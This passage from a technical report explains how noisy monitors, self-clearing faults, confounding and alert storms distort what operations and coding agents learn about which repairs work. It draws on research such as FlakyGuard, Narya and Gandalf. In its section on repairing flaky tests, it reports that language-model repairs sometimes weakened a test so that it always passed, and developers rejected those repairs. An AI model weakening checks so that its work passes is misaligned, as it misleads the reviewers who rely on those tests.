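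A test's error rate also depends on where it runs. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 649 projects in OpenStack, an open-source system for running clouds, and found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects and stable in others. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026), only 62 of 137 known flaky tests gave differing results on new hardware, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs. A team therefore can't assume that a test's false-failure rate on one cluster of machines will hold on another.

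#### Repairing flaky tests

*FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to repair flaky tests at Uber. It runs a test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure and records which functions the program calls. A language model then follows these calls, selects the functions that seem relevant and proposes a change to the test. The system keeps the change only if the test passes another 1,000 runs, and then sends it to developers.

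Over six months, the system tried to repair 1,115 flaky tests. It reproduced the failure in 798 and produced repairs for 380. Developers accepted 197 repairs, or 18% of the tests attempted. Among the accepted repairs, 37% concerned programs whose parts ran in an unpredictable order, and 33% concerned data whose order the programming language doesn't guarantee. The system used ChatGPT o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models could probably repair more.

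Removing a false failure can create a false success, as some of the rejected repairs did. One test required a function to be called exactly once, but sometimes ended before the call. An easy repair allowed the call to happen once or not at all. The test then passed every time, even if a real fault prevented the call. Developers told Li and colleagues that they did not want such repairs. A handful of other repairs were rejected for changing what the test checked, for instance by deleting some of its requirements. Even a thousand successful runs cannot reveal this problem, because a weakened test passes more easily.

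A thousand runs don't rule out rare flakiness either. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs, according to the formula in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), so 37% of such tests would look stable.

#### Tests written by agents

If an agent writes the test for its own change, the test itself can be unreliable. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, had two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, write tests for four database systems and ran each test 30 times. For SAP HANA, a commercial database, 5 of GPT-4o's 1,678 passing tests were flaky (0.3%), compared with 13 of 19,947 existing tests (0.07%). For MySQL, the generated tests were flaky less often than the existing ones, at 1 of 550 (0.2%) compared with 13 of 2,127 (0.6%). These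 counts are too small to show that the models wrote flakier tests in general. Of the models' 115 flaky tests, 63% were flaky because they assumed an order of results that the database doesn't guarantee.

The models also copied an unreliable check from their examples. Berndt and colleagues took existing tests, added a check that failed at random half of the time, and asked the models to write more tests. The random check reappeared in about two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL. The researchers suggest that models copy more from the prompt when they were not trained on a system's code, which would also apply to a company's private software.

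Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared test files written by agents and by people in open-source projects. They counted code patterns that often cause flakiness, such as random numbers and reading from disk, and found 0.41 per file for agents and 0.30 for people. The counts only indicate risk, because a test can contain these patterns and still be reliable.

### Tests that are always wrong

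Badly designed tests can be harder to spot than flaky ones because they can give the same wrong result every time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined this problem in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing software and hidden tests check the result. An automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher who reviewed the findings of investigating agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, and experienced engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

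Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, so they reject correct solutions. Others check too little of the requested feature and accept incomplete solutions. Insufficient checking was the most common problem the engineers found. They reported it in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review, and the two groups disagreed more about this problem than about any other.

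On these tasks, the best models' success rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, some of those successes must be on broken tasks. Rerunning a test cannot reveal such an error, so people and agents had to compare the test with the task description and with the solutions it had accepted or rejected.

### Repeating a check

Repeating a check can reduce random errors, but the effect depends on how a team combines the results. The following table uses the monitor from the earlier examples, which accepts 10% of failed repairs and rejects 5% of successful ones. It assumes that the errors in three checks are independent, meaning that one wrong result doesn't make another more likely.

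| Rule | False-success rate | False-failure rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Success if at least one of three checks passes | 27.1% | 0.01% | 0.73 |
| Success if at least two of three pass | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.96 |
| Success only if all three pass | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.86 |

Developers often rerun a failed test until it passes, which is the rule in the second row. It nearly eliminates false failures, but it also gives bad changes three chances to pass, and *J* falls below its value for a single check. In 2016, developers at Google could use a version of this rule by marking a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco warned that this encouraged developers to ignore flakiness until a test failed that many times.

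Ge and Zhang measured how many reruns are needed. In a preliminary analysis, 99% of the flaky parts of builds passed within five reruns. Ten reruns were not always enough. Of 50 sampled parts that had failed every time, four turned out to be flaky on manual inspection. Reruns also delayed the final result. For builds that someone reran, the median time from the first start to the final result was two hours, compared with two minutes for other builds. The two hours include the wait until a developer decided to rerun the build.

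#### Three failures in a row

Monitoring systems often require several consecutive failed checks before they report an outage. If 5% of checks on a healthy service fail by mistake, and the errors are independent, the chance of three false failures in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. A monitor that checks every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so it would report about one false outage a day for each server.

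Independence is often a poor assumption. Suppose that for 1% of the time a network problem between the monitor and the service makes every check fail, and that the remaining errors are independent. If *s* is the share of time with the shared problem and *q* is the error rate otherwise, then:

chance of *k* false failures in a row = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*^*k*

With *s* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.04, a single check still fails by mistake about 5% of the time. But the chance of three consecutive false failures is now about 1 in 100, which is 80 times the earlier figure. Requiring ten failures instead of three hardly lowers this chance, because all ten checks fail while the network problem lasts.

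Flaky software tests often share a cause. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) analysed 24 Java projects whose tests another group had run 10,000 times. Of the 810 flaky tests, 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail together, and these groups averaged 13.5 tests. Network problems contributed to 25 of the 45 groups, and outside services or libraries to 14. In one project, two login tests failed in exactly the same 8 of the 10,000 runs. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about once in 1.6 million runs.

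*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) assumed that failures were independent when it estimated how many reruns a team needs, but only after removing failures that had affected many tests at once. An operations agent can't remove such failures as easily, because it works during the outages that cause them.

Waiting longer between checks helps if the shared cause is brief. Three checks ten minutes apart would outlast a five-minute network problem, but they take 20 minutes, while three checks 30 seconds apart take one minute. In Micco's example, a test that takes 15 minutes needs 45 minutes to fail three times. If the monitor must confirm a fault before anyone acts, this delay prolongs the outage. A delay in confirming a recovery does less harm because the service may already be working, but a longer wait also gives unrelated events more time to change the result.

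### Comparing different monitors

A second monitor that fails for different reasons than the first adds more information than a repeated check. For the online shop, a test purchase from outside the company's network could supplement the health check on the server. The purchase would detect a gray failure that the server's check misses. If the purchase failed because of the outside network, the server's check could show this. SDO similarly uses a health judge that is independent of the agent.

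*Hybrid Monitoring for Early Fault Detection in Cloud-Native 5G Systems* (2026) describes a system that measures the delay between machines as well as running standard health checks, which detect whether a program is running but not whether it is slow. In experiments with deliberately inserted faults, the system detected unusual or unstable delays within 2 to 10 seconds. But the number of measurements grows roughly with the square of the number of machines, from 45 pairs for 10 machines to almost 500,000 for 1,000. The researchers set the alarm limits by hand based on preliminary runs, and other infrastructure would probably need new ones.

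Two monitors that share a network, a clock or a source of metrics can agree and both be wrong. A team also has to decide what to do when they disagree. Counting a repair as successful only when both monitors report health reduces spurious successes but increases spurious failures. Accepting one healthy report does the opposite. The team can also record the result as unknown until someone has more evidence.

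### Recording an unknown verdict

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three possible verdicts for tests of AI agents: pass, fail and inconclusive. It runs an agent several times and calculates a confidence interval, a range of success rates that fits the results. If that range includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates, the verdict is inconclusive. When the number of runs is fixed in advance, detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of each scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, testing 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj reduced the number of runs by 78% with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

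An agent gets only one attempt at a repair during an outage, so this calculation doesn't apply directly. But the agent can still record the outcome as "unknown" when metrics are missing, when the health check is flapping or when monitors disagree. In the AWS case, it could have avoided recording the removal of healthy machines as a success.

An agent that ignores unknown verdicts can introduce a new bias. Suppose it restarts a server in 100 incidents and the restart works in 50. Servers that fail to restart often send no metrics, so the verdict is unknown for 30 of the 50 failures but only 5 of the 50 successes. Among the incidents with a known verdict, the restart worked in 45 of 65, or 69%, although its true success rate is 50%. To avoid this error, someone has to establish the true result for at least a random sample of the unknown cases.

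## Unstable environments: results the agent did not cause

Even a perfect monitor reports only whether the service recovered, not why. An agent can therefore get credit for a recovery it didn't cause, and a correct repair can seem useless because something else keeps the service down.

### Faults that end by themselves

Many faults end without any repair. A network link comes back, a nightly job finishes, or a burst of traffic passes. Let *u* be the share of faults that clear unaided before the agent checks the result, and *e* the share that its action cures. Suppose the two are independent, meaning that the action is equally likely to cure a fault whether or not that fault would have cleared anyway. The fault then persists only if it neither clears nor responds to the action:

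recorded success rate = 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *e*) = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *e*

Say that a restart cures 50% of faults and a rollback 80%. An agent uses restarts for brief faults, 70% of which clear unaided, and rollbacks for lasting faults, 10% of which do. The recorded success rates are:

- restart: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85
- rollback: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

The restart has the better record, although it is the worse repair. Without any action, 70% of the brief faults and 10% of the lasting ones would have ended, so the restart added 15 percentage points and the rollback added 72. The formula has the same form as the one for wrong verdicts, with *a* = *u* and *b* = 0, but here a more accurate monitor would not help.

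The comparison is unfair because the agent uses the two repairs on different faults. If it used both repairs on both kinds, the same formula would give:

| | No action | Restart | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief faults | 70% | 85% | 94% |
| Lasting faults | 10% | 55% | 82% |

The rollback is better in both rows. When one option is better within every group but looks worse in the combined figures, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox. An agent that always restarts for brief faults and always rolls back for lasting ones records only two of these six numbers, 85% and 82%. No analysis of its records can supply the other four.

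A team that knows *u* can calculate the cure rate, since *e* = (recorded rate − *u*) / (1 − *u*). When most faults clear unaided, a small error in *u* changes the result considerably. If the team puts *u* at 0.75 for brief faults when it is really 0.70, the restart's estimated cure rate drops from 50% to 40%. The same five-point error for lasting faults moves the rollback's rate by only one point. The formula also assumes that an action's chance of curing a fault doesn't depend on whether the fault would clear unaided. This is doubtful for restarts, because they tend to cure temporary problems, which are also the most likely to clear. If a restart cured only faults that were about to end anyway, it would add nothing, but its recorded success rate would still be 70%.

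Waiting before acting removes some of these false credits. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an old rule at Microsoft's Azure cloud for physical machines that had stopped sending heartbeats. The controlling software gave the machine a set time to recover, rebooted it if it didn't, and waited again before moving its virtual machines (the simulated computers that customers rent) to other hardware. Waiting also prolongs every fault that does need a repair. SRE-Marathon, a benchmark for operations agents, counts a repair only if the fault is still active when the agent acts. This excludes faults that had already ended, but not those that were about to end anyway.

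### Regression to the mean

Agents act when a metric is at its worst, and a fluctuating metric tends to improve from its worst point whatever anyone does. This is regression to the mean. If *r* is the correlation between one reading and the next, then for bell-shaped fluctuations:

expected next reading = mean + *r* × (current reading − mean)

Suppose the shop's error rate fluctuates around 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and an alert fires above 5%. A reading of 5.4% triggers a restart that has no effect. With *r* = 0.5, the expected next reading is 4.2%, and there is an 82% chance that it falls below the alert limit and the restart is judged a success.

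If readings five minutes apart are more alike, with *r* = 0.9, the next one falls below the limit only 36% of the time. A reading taken an hour later falls below it about 92% of the time, if the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each reading. Waiting longer is a good way to check that a recovery lasts, but it also gives the metric more time to drift back to normal on its own.

Actions with unusually good records regress as well. If an agent tries ten repairs five times each, and every repair works 60% of the time, the best record will show a success rate of about 91% on average. If the agent adopts that repair, the repair will still work only 60% of the time, and the agent may conclude that the system has changed.

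### Other people's changes and shared hardware

Large systems change constantly, so an agent's repair often coincides with someone else's. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) reported in *Gandalf* that Azure teams started more than 300 rollouts (gradual installations of new software or settings) a day, and that about 45% of clusters received several in one day. If colleagues make 12 changes a day to a service at random times, there is a 22% chance that at least one falls within the half hour after an agent's repair. Most such changes are unrelated to the fault, but during an outage engineers are often working on the same problem as the agent.

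The hardware can also change speed. Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one physical machine, and these virtual machines compete for memory and cache, the small fast memory next to the processor. *TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025) measured this variation in speed on more than 43,000 Azure virtual machines over 68 weeks. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was below 1% for processors and disks, much lower than older studies found, but about 5% for memory and roughly 9–14% for cache and operating-system functions.

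Cheaper "burstable" machines vary far more. They run fast until they use up their credit, then slow down until it builds up again. In the same study, a database on such a machine lost more than half its speed when its disk credit ran out. An agent that restarts the database during the slow period may be rewarded for a recovery that happened because the pause in use let the credit build up.

### Metastable failures

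Most of the examples so far have been spurious successes. A metastable failure produces a spurious failure. The service stays down after someone removes the original cause, because the resulting overload keeps itself going.

Suppose the shop's servers can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers send 700. A faulty configuration then cuts the capacity to 500. Requests time out, and customers' apps try each one up to three times, so as many as 2,100 requests a second arrive. The agent rolls the configuration back and the capacity returns to 1,000, but up to 2,100 requests a second are still arriving. Requests wait in the queue so long that the apps give up on them before a server answers. The servers work at full speed on these abandoned requests, and the retries continue.

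The monitor correctly reports that checkout is still failing, so the rollback is recorded as a failure. If the agent then blocks most traffic for two minutes, the queue empties, the shop recovers, and the traffic block is recorded as the fix. But blocking traffic alone would have failed, because 700 requests a second would have overloaded the faulty configuration again as soon as the block ended. Recovery required both actions, so an agent that credits only the traffic block learns to skip the rollback.

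AWS's outage of October 2025 included such a phase. According to AWS's summary, after engineers restored the database's addresses, the system that manages the physical machines for virtual servers could not catch up. It had to reconnect to a huge number of machines, and many attempts timed out before finishing, which added more work to the queue. New servers started successfully only after engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of that system. A test of whether customers could start a server would have marked the address repair as a failure for three hours.

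An agent can reduce this error by checking the direct effect of its repair separately from the health of the service. In the shop, the agent would first check whether capacity is back at 1,000 requests a second, then whether customers can pay. If capacity is back but customers still cannot pay, that suggests the repair worked and something else is keeping the service down.

### Random assignment in production

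The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without an action is to choose at random which incidents get it. The incidents that get the action and those that don't will then have similar shares of faults that end on their own, lucky fluctuations and other people's repairs, so the difference between their recovery rates shows the action's effect.

Microsoft did this at scale with Narya, described in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao et al., 2020). Narya predicts which of Azure's physical machines are likely to fail within the next seven days and acts before they do. It can stop placing new virtual machines on a suspect machine, move the running ones elsewhere, reload the operating system, send the machine for repair, or do nothing. Some experiments include a no-action group as the baseline. Microsoft measures success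 by the number of interruptions to customers' virtual machines, mainly reboots and lost heartbeats.

Several details of the design protect the comparison:

- Narya calculates a machine's group from its identification number and the experiment's name, so a machine that it flags repeatedly gets the same action each time. Otherwise, lasting damage from one action could count against another.
- It counts interruptions from the moment of the decision. Some actions take days to start, and if counting began only then, unrelated interruptions during the delay would count against the fast actions alone.
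- It keeps a machine in the results of its assigned group even if another rule overrides the action.
- It observes each machine for 10 to 30 days, because the consequences of some actions appear late.

In March 2020, across nine experiments, Narya's choices led to an estimated 26% fewer interruptions than the fixed plan they replaced. Choosing the best available action from the start would have reduced interruptions by 35%. The experiments that reached a clear result took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of 29.5. Two others ended without a clear result.

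When a certain disk error appeared, 85% of the machines failed within a week. The engineers were surprised that moving the virtual machines away made little difference at first. Many machines failed before the move could finish, and the experiment ran from July to December 2019 before it showed a saving of about 28%. In a later experiment, Narya tried to reload the operating system on 51 machines after the same error. The reload never worked because the machines failed the preliminary checks.

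For some faults, Narya uses a bandit instead of fixed groups. The method, Thompson sampling, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far, so weak actions become rarer during the experiment. Levy and colleagues estimate that this would have reduced interruptions by a further 14.4% in February and March 2020. The bandit saved 8.5% when it waited for the full observation period, compared with 7.1% when it learned from results on the day of the action. It also needed safeguards, such as a minimum share of 5–10% for exploration. In simulations of the disk error without such safeguards, it settled on a single action in 27% of cases, and in about a fifth of those cases the action was the worst one.

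Microsoft has since built Narya into a larger system, AFPD, which began operating in 2024. According to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, AFPD has reduced reboots by a further 36%.

#### The cost during an outage

Narya can run experiments because it acts before a failure and has hundreds or thousands of requests a day. An agent that repairs outages has neither advantage. The standard test needs about 118 incidents in each group to show that the restart from the earlier example beats no action for brief faults (85% against 70%). If the agent left 118 faults alone, about 18 outages would continue that a restart would have ended. The rollback's effect on lasting faults (82% against 10%) is so large that a handful of incidents would reveal it, but few companies would leave even one payment outage alone for an experiment.

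A less disruptive option is to randomise between two plausible repairs. This shows which repair is better, but not whether either is better than waiting. A team can also delay the action by five minutes in a random half of incidents and compare recovery between the two halves at the five-minute mark. This adds at most five minutes to any customer's wait.

If several identical servers have the same fault, the agent can run an experiment within one incident. Suppose it restarts a random five of ten servers and waits ten minutes. If all ten recover, the restart probably wasn't the reason. If only the restarted five recover, luck is an unlikely explanation. Even if exactly five servers were about to recover anyway, a random choice would pick those five only once in 252 times. The comparison fails if the servers affect each other, for example if restarting half of them reduces the load on a shared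 database, which helps the rest.

### Results that the action hides

An agent that acts on predictions removes some of the evidence of whether they were correct. When Narya flags a machine and moves its virtual machines away, nobody can observe whether the machine would have failed under its old workload, so its true label remains unknown.

This becomes a problem when the predictor learns from its own alarms. At Azure, where Gandalf and Narya run, engineers retrain such models weekly or monthly to keep up with new hardware and software. If a model flags 100 machines, only 80 of which would have failed, and the next version trains on all 100 as failures, 20 of those labels are wrong. The new version then flags more healthy machines like those 20 and acts on them too, which again hides whether they would have failed.

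In *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the effect over four successive periods. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the model detects. On Azure data, F1 fell from 78% to 57% despite regular retraining. It fell by 14 points on public disk data from Alibaba and by 8 points on public disk data from Backblaze. Changes in the machines may explain some of the decline, although each new model was trained on the most recent data. The researchers' remedy, Uptake, treats every uncertain case as partly a failure and partly healthy during training. It raised F1 by about 5% over the best alternative.

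A held-out group gives better labels but lets more machines fail. If the agent leaves a random tenth of the flagged machines alone, it can see how many of them fail. With 100 flagged machines, about eight that it could have saved would fail. Narya has a less harmful partial substitute, because technicians examine many of the machines it takes out of service and can often confirm the suspected hardware fault. A restarted program leaves no broken part to examine, so the agent would have to save the program's logs and memory before restarting it.

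### Matched comparisons

Where random assignment costs too much, a team can compare incidents that were alike before the action. In the earlier example, this means comparing restarts and rollbacks separately for brief and for lasting faults, and then weighting the results by how common each kind is:

success rate if used everywhere = sum over all kinds of (share of that kind × the action's success rate on it)

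If half of all faults are brief, a restart would succeed in 70% of incidents and a rollback in 88%. The adjustment restores the correct ranking of the repairs, as long as the agent has sometimes used each repair on each kind of fault.

Deoxys, a newer Azure system than Narya, applies this idea to machines that have stopped responding. It chooses between rebooting a machine and moving its virtual machines to other hardware (redeployment), and it learns only from records of the old rule. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid assigning actions at random because a wrong choice on many machines would disrupt customers. But in the raw records, a machine's condition affects both the action it received and how long it was down.

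The method, double machine learning, has two stages. In the first, one model predicts the downtime from the diagnostic signals, such as error codes and earlier failures, and another predicts which action the old rule would take. The second stage looks at what these predictions leave unexplained:

actual downtime − predicted downtime = *θ* × (actual action − predicted action) + random error

The action is 1 for a redeployment and 0 for a reboot, and *θ* is the extra downtime from redeploying a machine with the given signals. If the old rule redeployed 20% of such machines, the right-hand difference is 0.8 for those and −0.2 for the rest, so the data contain a comparison between the two actions. If the old rule always rebooted machines with certain signals, the difference is always zero for them and the records contain no information about *θ*. Deoxys goes back to the old rule when its estimate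 is too uncertain and close to zero.

At Microsoft, Deoxys reduced the average downtime of virtual machines by 53% and the interruption rate by 49.5% compared with the old rule. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each machine to the old or the new policy, using a hash of its identification number. They avoided randomising single actions, but still had to randomise policies to find out whether the method worked.

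The method also assumes that the recorded signals include everything that influenced the choice of action. This is plausible for a fixed rule with a known list of inputs. But an operations agent based on a language model reads free text, and may choose a restart because of a remark in a log that the recorded signals don't include.

#### Separating a rollout from background faults

Gandalf decides whether a rollout caused new faults by matching across time and machines. In one case, programs on more than 200 clusters were failing after an operating system update, but they had also been failing before it because of defective firmware (the software built into hardware). A monitor that used only data from after the update would have attributed the failures to the update.

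The system first compares the number of faults of each type with a forecast from the past 30 days and looks for large deviations. It then counts each fault on a machine as a vote against every component that the machine received before the fault, and as a veto for every component that it received afterwards. With *P* votes and *B* vetoes, the score for a time window is:

score = weight × log((*P* − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1))

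The score is positive only if *P* is more than twice *B*, so a rollout with 40 votes is a suspect if it has 3 vetoes but not if it has 35. Gandalf adds up four windows, with weights of 8 for the first hour after the rollout, 4 for the first day, 2 for the first three days and 1 for the whole period since. It ignores a rollout that reached fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault, and it reduces the scores of old rollouts over time. Finally, a classifier decides whether the damage is large enough to stop the rollout.

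Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in rollouts to the machines that host customers' virtual machines. Its precision (the share of alarms that are right) was 92.4%, and no bad rollout to these machines caused a major outage. For the services that manage those machines, it assessed more than 1,200 regional rollouts, raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. When Li, Cheng and colleagues removed the vetoes, precision fell by 8.7%. Removing the reduction for old rollouts lowered precision by 58.8%, because new faults with a familiar error message then counted against old rollouts.

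Engineers sometimes misattributed faults too. One team dismissed an alarm and continued the rollout because, in its experience, the faults were unrelated to its component. Gandalf stopped the rollout again at the next stage, and further investigation showed that the component was at fault. But Gandalf also misattributed faults when cause and effect were far apart. One faulty update deleted a folder, which caused no harm until a customer's later update needed it. Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update.

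The vetoes and the 80% rule work because a rollout reaches many machines at different times, so there are always machines without it to compare against. An agent that repairs a single database can only compare that database before and after the repair, so a fault that ended on its own looks the same as one the agent fixed.

### Repeated trials

Repeating a trial averages out chance effects that differ from one trial to the next. TUNA applies this to tuning, in which an optimiser proposes settings for a program, measures the program's speed with them, and uses the result to choose the next settings. Freischuetz and colleagues first added artificial noise to measurements of a database on otherwise undisturbed machines. With 5% noise, the optimiser needed 100 proposals to reach the database speed it reached in 40 without noise. With 10% noise, the optimiser was 4.35 times slower to reach that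 speed.

Noise also led to bad final choices. The researchers tuned a database 30 times, each time on one of 30 identically configured virtual machines, and then tried each winning configuration on ten new ones. Of the 30 winners, 13 were unstable, and some lost more than 70% of their speed on certain machines. The hardware's own variation was much too small to explain this. Under the unstable configurations, the database estimated that two ways of running a query were almost equally efficient, when one took about a hundred times longer. Tiny differences between machines then determined which one it picked. In a single test on a machine where it picked the faster one, such a configuration would have looked like a great success.

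TUNA tests each proposed configuration on one machine, the promising ones on a few more, and the best on ten. If the gap between the fastest and slowest result exceeds 30% of the average, TUNA halves the reported speed so that the optimiser avoids similar configurations. For stable configurations, a model trained on processor and memory metrics corrects the results for noise, and TUNA reports the lowest corrected result. For example, measurements of 500, 450 and 530 transactions per second differ by at most 16% of their average, so the configuration counts as stable. The model corrects them to 460, 500 and 520, and TUNA reports 460 to the optimiser.

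On a standard test of database transactions, TUNA's configurations averaged 1,925 transactions per second, compared with 1,989 for the conventional method of tuning on one machine, but their standard deviation was a third as large (69 against 206). One of Microsoft's own workloads finished in 33 seconds with TUNA's configurations, instead of 63. TUNA used ten machines for eight hours in these comparisons, while the conventional method used one. When both had the same number of measurements on the transaction test, TUNA's average speed was 9.2% higher and its standard deviation was 88% lower.

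An outage allows such repetition only if a team can recreate the fault in a test system.

#### Variation from the agent itself

The agent's own behaviour also varies. Coding agents provide the best measurements of this, because the same task can be restarted from an identical state. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that decide whether the agent has solved them. The runs covered all 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools) and two randomness settings, with each combination run ten times.

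The share of solved tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run of the same combination. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation remain. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

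One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% in all five. For more than a third of the tasks, the result of a single try depended on chance, so an agent that writes a lesson after one failure may be explaining a failure that happened by chance.

The same variation limits what a team can learn from testing an agent before and after an update. If *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *δ* is the improvement the team wants to detect, the team must run the full benchmark about 16 × (*σ*/*δ*)² times on each version. With the typical *σ* of 1.5 points, that is 9 runs per version to detect an improvement of two points and 36 to detect one point. Published improvements are often two or three points, and a gain of that size between two single runs may be due to chance alone.

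The spread in results between runs differs by agent and task. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of an earlier coding agent each solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of tasks, although results on individual tasks changed considerably. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises teams to measure the spread in their own setting first. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, results varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications, because runs could diverge at each decision. An agent repairing an incident often has to use logs, a database and a deployment tool, so its results may vary more than those of coding agents that work within one project.

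## Alert storms: many alerts from few causes

Repeated trials reduce the effect of chance only if they are separate events. An alert storm is a burst of far more alerts than usual, most of them caused by one or a few faults. An agent that receives hundreds of alerts in a storm may therefore have only one event to learn from.

In an alert storm, alerts come from different rules and components within a short time, and most of them stop once someone repairs the original fault. Fifty unrelated faults can also produce a flood of alerts, but each fault needs its own repair and gives the agent separate evidence about what works. A single badly set alert rule can send the same warning hundreds of times when nothing is wrong, in which case the agent has no repair to learn.

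Researchers use different thresholds for an alert storm. Nengwen Zhao and colleagues, who published the first empirical study of alert storms in 2020, used the term for roughly hundreds of alerts within a minute. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) counted more than 100 alerts an hour from one region of Huawei Cloud as a storm. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied an internet company, Company-X, where more than 70% of systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute. Those systems would always be in a storm by the Huawei threshold, so a useful threshold has to depend on what is normal for each system.

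### How one fault sets off hundreds of alerts

Programs in a large system depend on each other, so a fault in one of them disturbs the programs that use it. Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems*, describe a failure from January 2023 that spread from a disk to an application:

1. The voltage of a solid-state drive in a storage server fell below its alarm limit.
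2. Reads and writes on the drive stalled.
3. A monitor reported an error in the storage process that used the drive.
4. Another monitor reported the storage node as unhealthy.
5. The health monitor for the whole storage cluster raised an alert.
6. Fewer programs managed to connect to Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory.

These six alerts are only a selection. The number grows quickly because each level has more components than the one below. If ten databases use a storage cluster and five services use each database, a storage fault can affect 61 components. If each component has three alert rules, that makes 183 alerts.

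Alerts further along the chain can also stop before the fault does. In a simplified example from Huawei Cloud, a storage service ran out of disk space, which triggered an alert from 6:36 to 6:46. Two databases then could not save changes, which triggered one alert from 6:38 to 6:40 and another from 6:39 to 6:44. An agent that restarted the first database at 6:39 and watched only that database's alert would have recorded a success while the storage alert was still active.

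### Misleading alerts in the field

Yang and colleagues analysed more than 4 million alerts from two years at Huawei Cloud and surveyed 18 on-call engineers. Storms occurred weekly or even daily, and 17 of the engineers found them very tiring. One storm produced 2,751 alerts from 200 rules in five hours. About 30% of each hour's alerts came from a single rule, a lowest-severity warning about the number of HAProxy processes (HAProxy is a program that distributes web traffic). A real storm can therefore contain both a cascade and a noisy rule. The extra load that a storm puts on the monitoring system may also delay new alerts.

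Many alerts were of little use even on their own. Some had names such as "Instance x is abnormal", which don't tell an engineer what is wrong. Others had the wrong severity. Still others came from rules about processor or disk use that had little to do with customers' experience, because the service could tolerate the fault. Thirteen of the 18 engineers thought such unsuitable or outdated rules had a high impact on diagnosis. If an agent reduces processor use to satisfy one of these rules, it may record a success even though the change made no difference to customers.

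At Company-X, some systems produced tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure. Yu and colleagues found two common kinds of noise. Persistent alerts stay on because a limit is too strict, and periodic alerts return on a schedule, for example when a machine restarts every night. If an agent judges its repairs by whether the alert stops, a persistent alert makes every repair look unsuccessful. A periodic alert stops on its own, so whatever the agent tried just before then looks like it worked, as with the nightly batch job described earlier.

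### One event counted many times

If an agent stores a verdict for every alert, a storm gives it many copies of nearly the same verdict. Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would contain as much information:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of alerts, *m* is the number in each storm, and *r* is the correlation between the verdicts on two alerts from the same storm. If all the alerts in a storm always get the same verdict, *r* is 1. If three storms of 200 alerts each give the agent 600 verdicts and *r* is 0.9, the effective sample size is 600 / (1 + 199 × 0.9), or about 3.3. The 600 verdicts are then about as informative as three independent ones. Even with a weak correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 29.

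The agent would be far too confident. If a restart worked in two of the three storms, the record might show 400 successes in 600 tries. If those tries were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be 63% to 70%. For two successes in three incidents, the interval is 9% to 99%. A written lesson that includes a count, such as "worked 400 times", would mislead for the same reason.

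A storm also distorts a bandit's estimates. In the earlier example, a restart had worked in 6 of 10 tries, and one more success raised its estimated success rate from 0.60 to 0.64. If that success comes from a storm of 40 alerts and the agent counts each alert as a separate success, the estimate rises to 46/50, or 0.92. If the restart's true success rate is 60%, the agent would need about 270 further incidents, each counted once, to bring the estimate down to 0.65.

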